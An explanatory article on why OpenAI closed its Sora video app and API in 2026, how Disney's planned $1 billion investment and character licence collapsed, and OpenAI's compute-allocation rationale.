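# Why OpenAI closed its Sora video app, and how its $1 billion deal with Disney ended

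## What Sora was and how it was closed

Sora was an AI video generator from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A user typed a description of a scene, and the software produced a short video. From September 2025, Sora was also the name of a phone app, a social network much like TikTok in which every clip was made with OpenAI's generator. On 24 March 2026, just under six months after the app's launch, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Disney's planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI fell through the same day. OpenAI gave little explanation for the closure at the time.

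The name Sora refers to both a model and an app. The model is the trained software, a very large set of numbers that turns a written description into a video. The app was the product people opened on their phones, which sent their requests to the model and showed them the results. An API, or application programming interface, is a paid channel through which other companies' software sends requests straight to the model. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the safety document for the second version of the model, lists the website sora.com, the phone app and a future API as separate ways to reach the same model. A company can close an app and keep the model running somewhere else, a distinction that at least one account of the Sora closure got wrong.

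All of this runs on compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. A training run is the long computation that prepares a model for use by adjusting its numbers to fit a large amount of data. Inference is the running of the finished model, repeated for every answer, image or video a user requests. A chip generating a video cannot help train the next model at the same time, so a free app with many users competes for hardware with everything else the company does.

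A world model predicts how a scene changes over time and in response to actions, such as where a cup will go if a robot arm pushes it. Robot developers want such models, and many researchers consider video key to building them.

### From the preview to the app

OpenAI first showed Sora on 15 February 2024 through a set of sample videos, including ones of an SUV on a mountain road, a couple walking in snowy Tokyo, and the California gold rush in the style of old film. For most of that year, only testers and a small group of artists and film-makers could use the model. On 9 December 2024, OpenAI opened it to subscribers of its paid plans, ChatGPT Plus and ChatGPT Pro, in the United States and Canada. The clips had no sound, and PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, recalled other well-known faults, such as floating objects and characters that changed from one shot to the next.

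OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. It added speech and sound effects in time with the picture, and OpenAI said that it obeyed the laws of physics better. OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), gives the example of a missed basketball shot. Older video models might move the ball into the hoop anyway to fit the prompt, whereas in Sora 2 it would bounce off the backboard. The Sora team wrote that a useful simulator of the world has to model failure as well as success, and presented the app as something enjoyable to do with the models "on the road to general-purpose simulation". Robotics, which OpenAI would bring up again when it closed Sora, was part of the project's stated purpose from the day the app came out.

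The team also compared the February 2024 model to GPT-1, OpenAI's little-known first language model, and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. With this comparison, the team was telling the public to expect another hit.

The app came out on the same day, at first by invitation only and for iPhones in the United States and Canada. OpenAI gave priority to heavy users of the first Sora and to Pro subscribers, then to people on its cheaper paid plans, then to everyone else. Each person it admitted received codes to invite friends. The API opened within a week, on 6 October, according to the developer changelog that TechInformed consulted. An Android version arrived about two months after the iPhone one.

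### The app as a user met it

Users with an invitation code could type a prompt or upload a photograph with no people in it, and the app returned a clip of about ten seconds with sound. They could post the clip publicly or send it to friends in a group message. Anyone who saw a clip could "remix" it by altering the prompt or adding themselves to the scene.

The feature that OpenAI promoted most let users add themselves to videos. OpenAI called this likeness a "cameo" and later renamed the feature "characters". According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), users followed instructions on camera so that the app could check that the face and voice belonged to the person holding the phone. After this one recording, the model could put that person into any scene. Users decided who else could use their cameo, could see every video that contained it, including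 other people's unposted drafts, and could delete a video or withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI was much less strict with copyrighted characters, which users could generate until the rights holder objected.

On launch day, the developer and blogger Willison (2025) singled out cameos as the most notable new feature apart from sound, which Google's rival model Veo 3 had offered since May. Willison guessed that OpenAI was trying to repeat with video the success of ChatGPT's image generator, which had brought in 100 million new users in a week in March 2025, largely because people enjoyed making pictures of themselves, their friends and their families. OpenAI itself says the team had played with an "upload yourself" tool for some months and had a lot of fun with it. It says it gave the app to the whole company a week before the launch, and colleagues reported making new friends.

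By default, the app's video feed favoured clips from people the user followed or interacted with, and clips that seemed likely to inspire the user to make something. Users could also adjust the feed by describing in ordinary words what they wanted to see. OpenAI said it was not designing the feed to maximise the time people spent in it, and it limited how many videos teenagers saw in a day. Downloaded clips carried a visible watermark and a digital record of their origin, but within about a week third-party programs could remove the watermark.

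The app was free. On the first day, OpenAI promised users "generous limits" on the number of videos but said these depended on compute. Its only stated plan for earning money was to let users pay for an extra video when demand exceeded the available chips.

### The last weeks

OpenAI gave little public sign in March 2026 that it was preparing to close Sora. On 12 March, according to TechInformed, it expanded the API with longer clips, sharper pictures from the more expensive version of the model, and a way to extend existing videos. The same day, *ChatGPT May Soon Generate Videos as OpenAI Eyes Sora Integration* (Curry, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI planned to build Sora into ChatGPT to get more people using it. The original report was *OpenAI Plans to Launch Sora Video AI in ChatGPT in Strategy Shift*, by Palazzolo and Muppidi for the technology news outlet The Information.

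On 13 March OpenAI switched off the first Sora for users in the United States. PiunikaWeb reported the company's explanation that Sora 1 ran on older models and infrastructure, and that maintaining two versions added complexity. Sora 1 videos, images, likes and remixes did not transfer automatically, and users lost anything they had not exported beforehand. The notice to users, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, described Sora 2 as the only video generation tool that Americans would have "going forward". Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora 2 as well.

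OpenAI released an editing tool for the app and website on 19 March. VentureBeat, a technology news site, noted that updates had continued until the week of the announcement, which made it more abrupt. The decision may have come late, or the people shipping the updates may not have known about it. Either way, the updates suggest that OpenAI had not been openly winding Sora down for months.

### 24 March 2026

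The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the closure on a Tuesday. That afternoon, Sora's account on X posted a farewell, which Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reproduces. The post thanked everyone who had made videos, shared them and built a community around them, and added, "What you made with Sora mattered, and we know this news is disappointing." It gave no reason for the closure but promised to share details later about dates and how users could keep their work.

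OpenAI sent reporters who asked for more information a two-sentence statement, which CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* prints in full. The first sentence said OpenAI had "decided to discontinue Sora in the consumer app and API". The second began "As we focus and compute demand grows" and said the Sora research team would continue working on world simulation to advance robots that help people with physical tasks. Because the statement mentions compute demand only in the sentence about the researchers' future work, readers have to infer any connection to the closure. The statement does not mention the app's popularity, copyright or Disney.

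OpenAI told its staff more that day, at a meeting and in a note from its chief executive, Sam Altman. China Daily's *OpenAI discontinues support for Sora, winds down Disney deal* (2026), a story from the news agency Bloomberg, reports that Altman told employees the company was concentrating on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, and on a new model code-named Spud, which he expected to be ready within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* adds that Altman was handing oversight of safety and security to other executives so that he could spend more time raising money and securing data centres.

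Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, then wrote to colleagues on Slack. He praised the small product team and said that running the app at such a scale had strengthened Sora's infrastructure. Research would now turn to systems that learn to simulate "arbitrary environments at high fidelity", and the "prize is automating the physical economy", according to passages Parekh quotes in *AI*, a newsletter post. Altman's note also gave the research team the long-term job of world simulation, especially for robotics. The public and internal messages agree about robotics, but only the internal ones named the products OpenAI was putting first, agents and Spud.

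### What closed and what stayed

OpenAI closed Sora's phone app, website and API. The website also made still images, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*, so closing it removed one way to use OpenAI's image tools. Image generation stayed in ChatGPT, as OpenAI confirmed in TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*.

OpenAI also reversed its plans for video in ChatGPT, according to Field (2026) in The Verge's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. The day after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported the company as saying that it would not support video generation in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform*, reported that Altman had told staff the same and had said that OpenAI would wind down the products that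 used its video models. Doolpa's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora App and API* (2026), a guide for developers, wrongly stated that Plus and Pro subscribers could still make Sora 2 videos in ChatGPT after the app closed. Reports of the plan had appeared less than two weeks earlier, and some readers may have taken it for a feature that already existed. Many people also reached Sora through a ChatGPT subscription, which probably added to the confusion.

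OpenAI's own pages also suggest that it has left video generation altogether. OpenAI later added a banner to its Sora 2 launch post saying that the product is no longer available and directing visitors to ChatGPT for making images. The banner doesn't mention video. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which lists the models that the company is withdrawing from developers, usually names a replacement for each one but shows only a dash for every Sora 2 model. Disney referred to OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business" in a statement that the Associated Press reported in OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

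The closure came in two stages. The app and website stopped on 26 April 2026, and the API on 24 September, exactly six months after the announcement. Six months is also the minimum notice that OpenAI's rules give developers before it withdraws a generally available model, so the later date probably reflects that rule more than any wish to keep selling video. (Later in the year The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was thinking of bringing Sora back.)

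Before the closure, users could download their videos from the Sora library. *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, a help page that OpenAI updated after the app closed, still directed users to a separate page with an export button, and they would get an email when their files were ready. OpenAI said that it might hold a final export period, which it would announce by email. After that it would permanently delete all data connected with a person's use of Sora, though it did not say when. Refund requests went through the ordinary process for ChatGPT subscriptions, and users could spend unused credits on Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software.

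Journalists and analysts have given three main explanations for the closure. The first is that OpenAI had more profitable uses for its chips. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, following the Wall Street Journal, describes the closure as a transfer of resources to such work. The second is that the public had lost interest in the app, and CBS News mentioned its declining popularity in its first report. The third is that disputes over copyright and over people's faces and voices had made Sora a liability, which Axios thought OpenAI would want to shed before going public.

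## The Disney agreement and how it ended

Disney's agreement with OpenAI was a little over three months old when it collapsed along with Sora. On 11 December 2025, Disney and OpenAI (2025) announced in the same statement on their websites that Disney would become the first major company to license its characters to Sora and would invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

### What the companies announced

The licence was to last three years and cover more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars. Sora users could have put the characters into short videos, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. ChatGPT's image generator would have used the same material for still images. The companies expected to release both features to the public in early 2026. They named about two dozen of the characters in advance, including Mickey Mouse, Cinderella, Simba, Groot, Yoda and Darth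 Vader.

The licence covered only "animated, masked and creature characters" and excluded actors' faces and voices. Users would have had Luke Skywalker only in an animated or illustrated version, probably because Disney owns the character but not Mark Hamill's face. Darth Vader avoids this problem because he wears a mask. The exclusion of voices also applied to cartoons, so a user could have made a clip with a Toy Story character, but not one in which it spoke with the film actor's voice.

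Disney also planned to show a selection of the fans' clips on its streaming service, Disney+. Disney would become a "major customer" of OpenAI, using its API to build new products, including some for Disney+, and giving Disney employees ChatGPT. It would also buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares and receive warrants to buy more. OpenAI promised age-appropriate policies, controls against illegal or harmful videos, and respect for people's right to control the use of their voice and likeness.

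Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, explained the decision in a joint CNBC interview with Sam Altman. He said Disney would "rather participate in the rather dramatic growth" of AI, as quoted in the Fortune article *‘Creativity is the new productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Lichtenberg pointed out how quickly relations had changed. People had been using OpenAI's tools to make Disney princesses without Disney's approval, and now Disney was going to be OpenAI's partner.

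Disney took a much harder line with Google. On 10 December, the day before the announcement, it sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that usually comes before a lawsuit. Disney accused Google of "infringing Disney's copyrights on a massive scale", according to Jin and Toonkel (2026), in *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal article. A dispute with ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the Seedance video model, followed in February 2026. The letter to Google and the licence to OpenAI were consistent, because an AI company that wanted Disney's characters could either agree terms, as OpenAI had, or expect to hear from Disney's lawyers.

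The licence might also have helped Disney in court. When American judges decide whether an unlicensed use of a work is legal as "fair use", they consider, among other things, the harm to the market for that work. An owner who has already sold a licence to one AI company can point to a market that another company is damaging. Jin and Toonkel write that, for Disney, the deal proved there was a business model in licensing its characters for AI.

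Some people saw the deal as ending the conflict between AI companies and all of Hollywood. That day, Fortune published *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025). Its headline also included the view of Matthew Sag, a law professor, that OpenAI had made itself "indispensable".

The Writers Guild of America, which represents Hollywood screenwriters, told its members that the deal appeared to sanction OpenAI's theft of their work and gave the value of that work to a technology company. It said it would meet Disney to question the company about the terms. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, was more guarded. It had received assurances from the two companies and said it would watch how they carried out the deal. The unions' different responses make sense given the terms. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices, but it covered characters created by writers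 and animators, and the announcement included no promise to pay them.

### Who would have paid whom

The companies did not mention a licence fee in their announcement. Five days later, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI deal to license Disney characters is entirely in stock* that OpenAI would pay for the characters entirely in warrants, with no cash fee, according to people who spoke to Ghaffary and Buckley.

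A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. The companies did not publish how many OpenAI shares Disney's warrants covered or at what price. If the warrants had covered one million shares at $100 each, for example, and the share price had risen to $150, Disney could have paid $100 million for stock worth $150 million, a gain of $50 million. If the price had fallen to $80, Disney would have left the warrants unused and received nothing for licensing its characters.

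Bloomberg's sources said the purpose was to align the two companies' financial incentives if Sora succeeded. But Sora was a small part of OpenAI, whose share price depended mostly on ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the value of Disney's warrants was only loosely tied to Sora's success.

In *OpenAI swaps equity for Disney IP to enhance Sora*, published by the technology news site DIGITIMES Asia, Chang and Kuo wrote that paying with equity eased the pressure on OpenAI's cash and avoided possible legal disputes. They also described the $1 billion as a stake Disney already held, but Disney had not yet bought any equity.

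Under these terms, nearly all the cash would have moved from Disney to OpenAI. Disney would have paid $1 billion for shares, plus regular fees for the API and ChatGPT, and would also have received warrants. The $1 billion would have been Disney's investment in OpenAI, not a fee from OpenAI for the use of Disney's characters.

The planned $1 billion investment was a substantial sum for Disney. It exceeded a full quarter's profit from the company's two main streaming services, as reported in *Disney+ and Hulu's Combined Q4 Profit Climbs to $824 Million* (Manfredi, 2026). OpenAI could do without the money more easily. In February 2026, according to TheWrap's report on the closure, it announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Disney's investment would have equaled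 less than 1% of that round and, at that valuation, bought a little over 0.1% of the company.

Disney's endorsement was harder to replace. Many people in the film industry feared that AI companies would take their work, and Jin and Toonkel considered Iger's public backing of the technology as important as the investment and the characters.

### Why the deal could lapse

The companies stated in their announcement that the deal was "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements", to approval by the companies and their boards, and to "customary closing conditions". Much of the announcement still reads as though the deal was done, because it says that the companies "have reached an agreement" and that Disney "will make" its investment.

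In December, Disney and OpenAI still had to negotiate the definitive agreement, which is the full binding contract. The money and shares change hands at closing, and closing conditions are what the parties agree must be true by then. Until closing, Disney would not have had to pay the $1 billion, and OpenAI would not have had to hand over any shares.

Disney added a legal notice for investors to its version of the announcement, listing reasons why events might turn out differently. The first was failure to sign definitive agreements, so Disney had told its shareholders on the first day that the deal might not happen. The list also included technological developments and "consumer preferences and use of product offerings". Public companies routinely publish such notices, so the wording doesn't show that Disney doubted Sora.

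It is less clear how far the negotiations got. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the transaction never closed and no money changed hands (*OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, in BusinessWorld). A source also told Axios that no money changed hands. Companies can sign a binding contract without closing the deal, so these reports do not settle whether one existed. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* describes the deal as still unfinalised in March.

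The lawyer Michael Traube thought the two companies probably never agreed on final terms, according to *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, a summary of Traube's comments by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed. Traube also said that OpenAI had no obligation to warn Disney. Traube speculated that ill feeling in the negotiations might have made OpenAI less willing to do so, but said this was unclear.

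The character licence seems unlikely to have taken effect separately from the share purchase, because the characters were due in Sora in early 2026 and the public still could not use them by late March. The companies' wording leaves some doubt, though, since "the transaction" could mean the whole package or only the purchase of shares.

### The last weeks of the partnership

Until the end, both companies behaved in public as if the deal was going ahead. In February, Iger told investors on Disney's earnings call that short videos made with Sora would soon appear on Disney+. Disney was then preparing Verts, a feed of vertical videos for Disney+, and introduced it on 12 March. According to Jin and Toonkel, Disney was also in talks to use ChatGPT across the company.

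They also describe a project that the December announcement had not mentioned. In the weeks before the closure, OpenAI began testing an enterprise version of Sora with extra safeguards. Selected Disney executives would have used it for work ranging from marketing campaigns to special effects, and OpenAI would have had no access to what they made. Disney expected to introduce it as early as that spring. When Altman went to Los Angeles in March for Vanity Fair's Oscars party, OpenAI was weeks away from being able to license its video tools to studios.

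Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders were looking for ways to retreat from Sora. They had been debating its future for some time, according to the Reuters report in BusinessWorld, but Disney's staff evidently did not know. On the evening of Monday 23 March, teams from the two companies met to work on a Sora project. Thirty minutes after the meeting, the Disney team heard that OpenAI was dropping Sora altogether. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters it was "a big rug-pull."

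Jin and Toonkel report in The Wall Street Journal that many Disney executives instead learned of the decision less than an hour before OpenAI announced it on Tuesday. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI told the working team on Monday evening and the news did not reach those executives until the next day. In either case, Disney had less than a full day's warning.

Some members of the Sora team were also surprised to hear the news on Tuesday morning, so a few people at Disney may have known before they did. Cartoon Brew notes that OpenAI had published a 750-word guide called "Creating with Sora safely" only the day before. We can therefore infer little from the secrecy about how OpenAI regarded Disney in particular.

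In public, Disney accepted OpenAI's decision without complaint. In a statement that TheWrap printed in full, a spokesperson said that Disney respected the decision and appreciated the "constructive collaboration" between the teams. The spokesperson added that Disney would "continue to engage with AI platforms" and look for new ways to reach fans while respecting intellectual property and creators' rights.

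### Whether Disney withdrew

Several outlets presented Disney as the party that withdrew from the deal. 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* described Disney as "pulling out of its billion-dollar investment", and Dark Horizons ran the headline *Disney Cancels OpenAI Deal As Sora Shutters*. A reader could easily conclude that Disney lost confidence in Sora and that OpenAI closed it for lack of a partner.

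OpenAI first decided to close Sora, and it told Disney at the last minute. The Hollywood Reporter's sources said that Disney was leaving the deal as a result, and Dark Horizons reports this order correctly in the text under its headline. OpenAI said on the Tuesday that the two companies were winding down their partnership, Bloomberg reported that day. Disney's executives were shocked, and its staff had been working on Sora the evening before, which suggests that Disney had not been planning to leave.

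In a narrower sense, Disney did withdraw, or at least chose not to continue with the parts of the agreement that didn't need Sora. ChatGPT could still make images, so Disney could have licensed its characters for still pictures. Disney could also still have tried to buy shares in OpenAI, which was still selling ChatGPT and access to its other models. One of Reuters' sources said the companies were discussing whether they could partner or invest in some other way. Five days after the announcement, Jin and Toonkel described the relationship as effectively dormant.

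Disney's change of leadership may have made a rescue of the deal less likely. Iger had worked on it with Altman and defended it on television, but Josh D'Amaro was taking over as chief executive just as Sora closed. TheWrap's *RIP Sora*, an analysis from that week, argued that neither company regretted the outcome. That seems to conflict with other reporters' accounts of shock at Disney, though people there may have been shocked by how the deal ended without wanting to revive it.

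### What the collapse meant for AI in Hollywood

404 Media called the deal's failure evidence that "AI slop", a dismissive name for mass-produced AI material, is not Hollywood's future. It argued that other attempts to use AI in Hollywood had been underwhelming, had failed to find an audience or seemed to have been shelved. It also saw the failure as a bad sign for Paramount's merger with Warner Brothers, arguing that the merger's debt makes sense only if AI drastically cuts the cost of blockbusters.

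Nobody tested the site's claim that no one wants slop on a service they pay for. Disney+ subscribers never had the chance to watch or ignore a Sora clip, and fans never made one with Disney's characters. The Sora app's shrinking audience is better evidence for the critics, although the app was free and lacked the characters that Disney would have brought.

Others saw the closure as the failure of one product at one company. Traube attributed it to Sora's limited prospects and OpenAI's wish to concentrate on productivity tools, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed. Gizmodo stressed that Disney was far from abandoning AI and quoted the company's statement as proof. The sequence of events supports this second reading, since OpenAI decided for its own reasons while Disney was still preparing to use Sora.

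The deal ended before it could show whether licensing characters to AI companies works, including whether fans would use the characters, whether subscribers would watch the results, and whether warrants were a fair price. It is also a weaker precedent than it looked in December, because it probably never became a contract. That makes it of limited help if Disney wants to persuade a court that a market for such licences exists.

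The collapse showed the risk to a studio of relying on one supplier's video model. Disney had tied a licence, a feature of its streaming service and a set of internal tools to OpenAI's model, and all of them stopped when OpenAI changed its priorities.

### Disney's agreements since

At the end of March 2026, Disney, under D'Amaro, was still discussing other AI tools with more than a dozen partners, a person familiar with the situation told Jin and Toonkel.

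Disney's next large agreement on fan videos was with TikTok. Disney (2026) announced it on 5 August as a "first-of-its-kind global deal". TikTok will offer its creators material from hundreds of Disney films and series, and videos by creators who opt in will appear both on TikTok and in Verts on Disney+. The companies planned to start with a pilot in the United States in the following months and expand to other countries later. They will also run a joint programme that gives successful creators rewards, publicity and invitations to events.

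Disney's agreement with TikTok clearly resembles the Sora deal, and CBS News' *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars* (2026) mentions the earlier licence. The companies' announcement does not mention AI, although the headline's phrase about people using Disney characters "to make videos" might suggest that TikTok had replaced OpenAI as the provider of a video generator. Disney and TikTok describe people making videos with "memorable scenes and moments" from existing films and shows, as TikTok fans have done for years. The companies do not rule out AI tools, so a creator might use one for editing, but AI video generation is not part of the agreement as announced.

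Disney has kept one part of the Sora plan, showing fan-made clips on Disney+, but dropped the video generator, which it may not have needed. By TikTok's internal count, fans shared an average of 6.5 million videos and other posts about film and television a day in 2025. Disney therefore already had a huge supply of fan-made material to choose from, without waiting for a new model or finding the chips to run it.

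Disney turned to Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, for AI generation. On 9 November 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year alliance that made Adobe an "Official AI Innovation Partner" of Disney (Adobe, 2026). Adobe will build image and media models customised on Disney's properties to reproduce its characters, settings and visual styles accurately. Disney's theme-park designers were already using one such model to turn hand-drawn sketches into finished concept art. Adobe will also work with the innovation centres at Disney's film studios and at ESPN, its sports network. As the marketing part of the alliance, Adobe will increase its presence across Disney's media platforms.

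This partly replaces the enterprise version of Sora, which Disney's executives had hoped to use for marketing and special effects. The customised models are for Disney's own creative teams, who decide what to make with them and what to publish. Neither Adobe nor TikTok has promised what OpenAI promised fans in December 2025, a way to create new scenes with Disney's characters by typing a sentence.

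## OpenAI's account: the chips were worth more elsewhere

In April 2026, a few weeks after announcing the closure, OpenAI's leaders explained the reason their public statement had only hinted at. "It's always about compute," Sam Altman told the podcast Mostly Human, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. Altman said that OpenAI had several times had to stop projects, including good ones, because another had started to work so well. This first happened with GPT-3, an early language model, when OpenAI shut down projects such as robotics (where it has now sent Sora's researchers). Altman believed it was happening again with the next generation of models and agents, which he had not expected three or six months earlier.

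The remark about timing helps explain why OpenAI launched a free video app in September 2025 and agreed to a three-year licence with Disney in December if chips were so scarce. According to Altman, OpenAI's other uses for the chips became more valuable over the winter.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made this case most fully to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can carry out hard tasks. He said OpenAI was "not even going to have enough compute to fund those two things", so entertainment had little chance of getting any.

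Brockman also gave a technical reason. He said the Sora models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Sora is a diffusion transformer, which turns random noise into video through many small corrections. OpenAI builds the GPT models differently, and has found that the same basic design can handle text, code, speech and still images. Research on that design can therefore improve several products, while most of the work on Sora improved only Sora. Brockman said this was why OpenAI could keep investing in ChatGPT's image generator after giving up video.

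### What a chip-hour is worth

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour on one chip costs OpenAI $3, and that a business customer would pay $10 to use that hour for writing software. If OpenAI spends the hour on free videos instead, it records a loss of $3. But it has also given up $10 in revenue, which would have turned that loss into a $7 profit.

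Now suppose that a film studio offers $5 for an hour of video generation. OpenAI would make $2, which is $5 less than it would make by serving the coding customer. A company with no spare chips can therefore gain by closing a profitable service. This could explain why OpenAI closed the paid API as well as the app. The app let users make about five ten-second clips a day for free, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

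The argument fails if OpenAI can easily get more chips. With a second chip at $3 an hour, it could serve both customers and make $9. The argument also fails if no coding customer is waiting, because an idle chip earns nothing.

The value of training is harder to estimate because no customer pays for the chip time used to build a new model, so the company has to guess what the model will earn later. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Jin and Toonkel of The Wall Street Journal that the company gives chips to whatever will produce the most long-term economic value. The rule is sensible, but it depends heavily on the judgement of the people making the forecasts.

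The shortage was real. Axios reported on the day of the closure that all the leading AI companies lacked processing power for both research and commercial work. But OpenAI's shortage was partly due to what it could afford, or thought it could. According to Futurism's *Code Crimson*, the company had recently cut its planned spending on AI infrastructure from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion by 2030.

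### The evidence from inside the company

Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from Jin and Toonkel's article in The Wall Street Journal. An internal dashboard shows OpenAI's researchers how the company divides its chips among teams. Some of them were surprised by how many went to Sora, since video tools earned little and did nothing to improve the language models. The Sora group worked separately from the core research team and was secretive about its work, and some former employees called it a startup within a startup. Nobody has published Sora's actual share of the chips.

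Competition for researchers may help explain why Sora had so many chips, since a company afraid of losing its best people may give their projects more resources than their prospects justify. In spring 2025 Meta tried to hire Bill Peebles, one of Sora's two creators. OpenAI kept him by raising his pay, and soon afterwards put him in charge of training a new video model and creating the app. Jin and Toonkel do not report that OpenAI promised him chips.

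By March 2026 the Sora team was about to train another model, which would generate videos inside ChatGPT. Video models cost far more to create than language models because they have to learn how whole moving scenes behave. OpenAI worked out what the training run would cost and cancelled it, along with the plan for video in ChatGPT.

The cancelled run is probably the best evidence for OpenAI's account. How many chips an app needs depends on how many people use it, but a training run ties up many chips before the product has any users. Without the run, OpenAI could have kept offering Sora 2, but its rivals would have gone on improving their models.

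OpenAI was also weeks away from finishing Spud and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the company had already moved Sora's chips to Spud before it announced the closure.

Axios reported that initial development of Spud was already complete on 24 March, which seems to contradict the Journal. Based on Brockman's description of the work, they could both be right. He told Kantrowitz that Spud was a new base model, the result of the long first stage of training. After that stage, a model practises solving problems, and OpenAI then refines its behaviour. So OpenAI had probably finished the first stage by late March, but still had to complete the later ones and serve a large number of users.

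OpenAI released Spud on 23 April under the name GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Paying subscribers got it first, in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Developers got API access the next day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The Sora app stopped two days after that. This timing is consistent with OpenAI freeing chips to run the new model, but also with it simply having given users a month's notice.

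OpenAI says GPT-5.5 improved most in coding, operating a computer, office work and early scientific research, none of which has much to do with video.

### Anthropic, Google and the superapp

OpenAI had changed its strategy before it closed Sora. On 16 March, The Wall Street Journal reported on a staff meeting at which Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told employees that the company was looking for areas to cut back. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," Simo said, in remarks that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* quotes from the Journal. The new priorities were business customers and coding, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026). Eight days later, Sora was gone. (So, within a few months, was Simo, whose departure eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) mentions.)

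The main pressure came from Anthropic, whose tool Claude Code could write software with little supervision and was winning over engineers across Silicon Valley. According to Jin and Toonkel, Anthropic's advances early in 2026 raised fears that AI would replace conventional business software and set off a brief fall in share prices. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’* reports that Simo told staff Anthropic's rise should be a "wake-up call".

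Brockman conceded to Kantrowitz that OpenAI had fallen behind. Its models had done very well in programming competitions, but the company had paid too little attention to how well they worked on the messy code that businesses use. It began working seriously on this around mid-2025, and by April 2026 Brockman thought it had caught up.

OpenAI also faced competition from Google. Google's Gemini app was becoming popular with consumers, and the release of its Gemini 3 model had led Altman to send his staff a "code red" alert, according to Built In. The consumer market was supposed to be OpenAI's strength, and Sora had been one of its attempts to build on that strength.

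OpenAI's answer to both companies was a "superapp", a single desktop program combining ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas browser* (2026) describes the plan. Brockman wanted the products to run on one system, with a shared memory of the user and a shared way of operating other software, instead of the several slightly different versions OpenAI had built before. The company planned to release the superapp in stages, starting by making Codex useful to people who do not write code. Sora, a separate social network for video, did not clearly fit this plan.

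The journalist Alex Heath (2026) was arriving at OpenAI's headquarters to interview the leaders of Codex when news broke that Sora was closing. Like Altman and Brockman, Heath said OpenAI was winding down side projects and moving the resources to coding agents because it had come to think these agents were useful for much more than coding.

### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI is private and does not have to publish its accounts, so the figures for 2025 come from documents that the independent journalist Ed Zitron obtained. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) summarises them. Revenue was $13.07 billion. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, and $7.5 billion on the direct costs of its services, probably in large part the cost of running its models for users. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion.

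Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the Financial Times put OpenAI's total spending at $34 billion. This agrees with Zitron's figures for revenue and operating loss, which add up to almost exactly that amount. OpenAI beat its revenue target of $10 billion but still spent more than two and a half times what it took in.

That operating loss comes to about $57 million a day. Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, so closing it could do little to reduce the total directly. If the closure made financial sense, it was mainly because of what OpenAI could earn by using the chips elsewhere.

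OpenAI was also preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Jin and Toonkel report that executives began to look more critically at Sora as they tightened spending before the offering. On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document American regulators review before such a sale. It said it had not decided on the timing and that "it may be a while", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By November it had put off any listing until 2027.

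An approaching IPO and a shortage of chips are separate reasons for closing a product. A company about to disclose its finances to investors might drop an unprofitable video app even if it had spare chips.

### The other cuts, and the growth that followed

Sora was one of several consumer projects that OpenAI abandoned or scaled back that spring. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that within a few days OpenAI abandoned Sora, shelved a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and scaled back Instant Checkout, which let people shop inside the chatbot. OpenAI had also dropped a planned social network, separate from Sora, by April, according to Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*.

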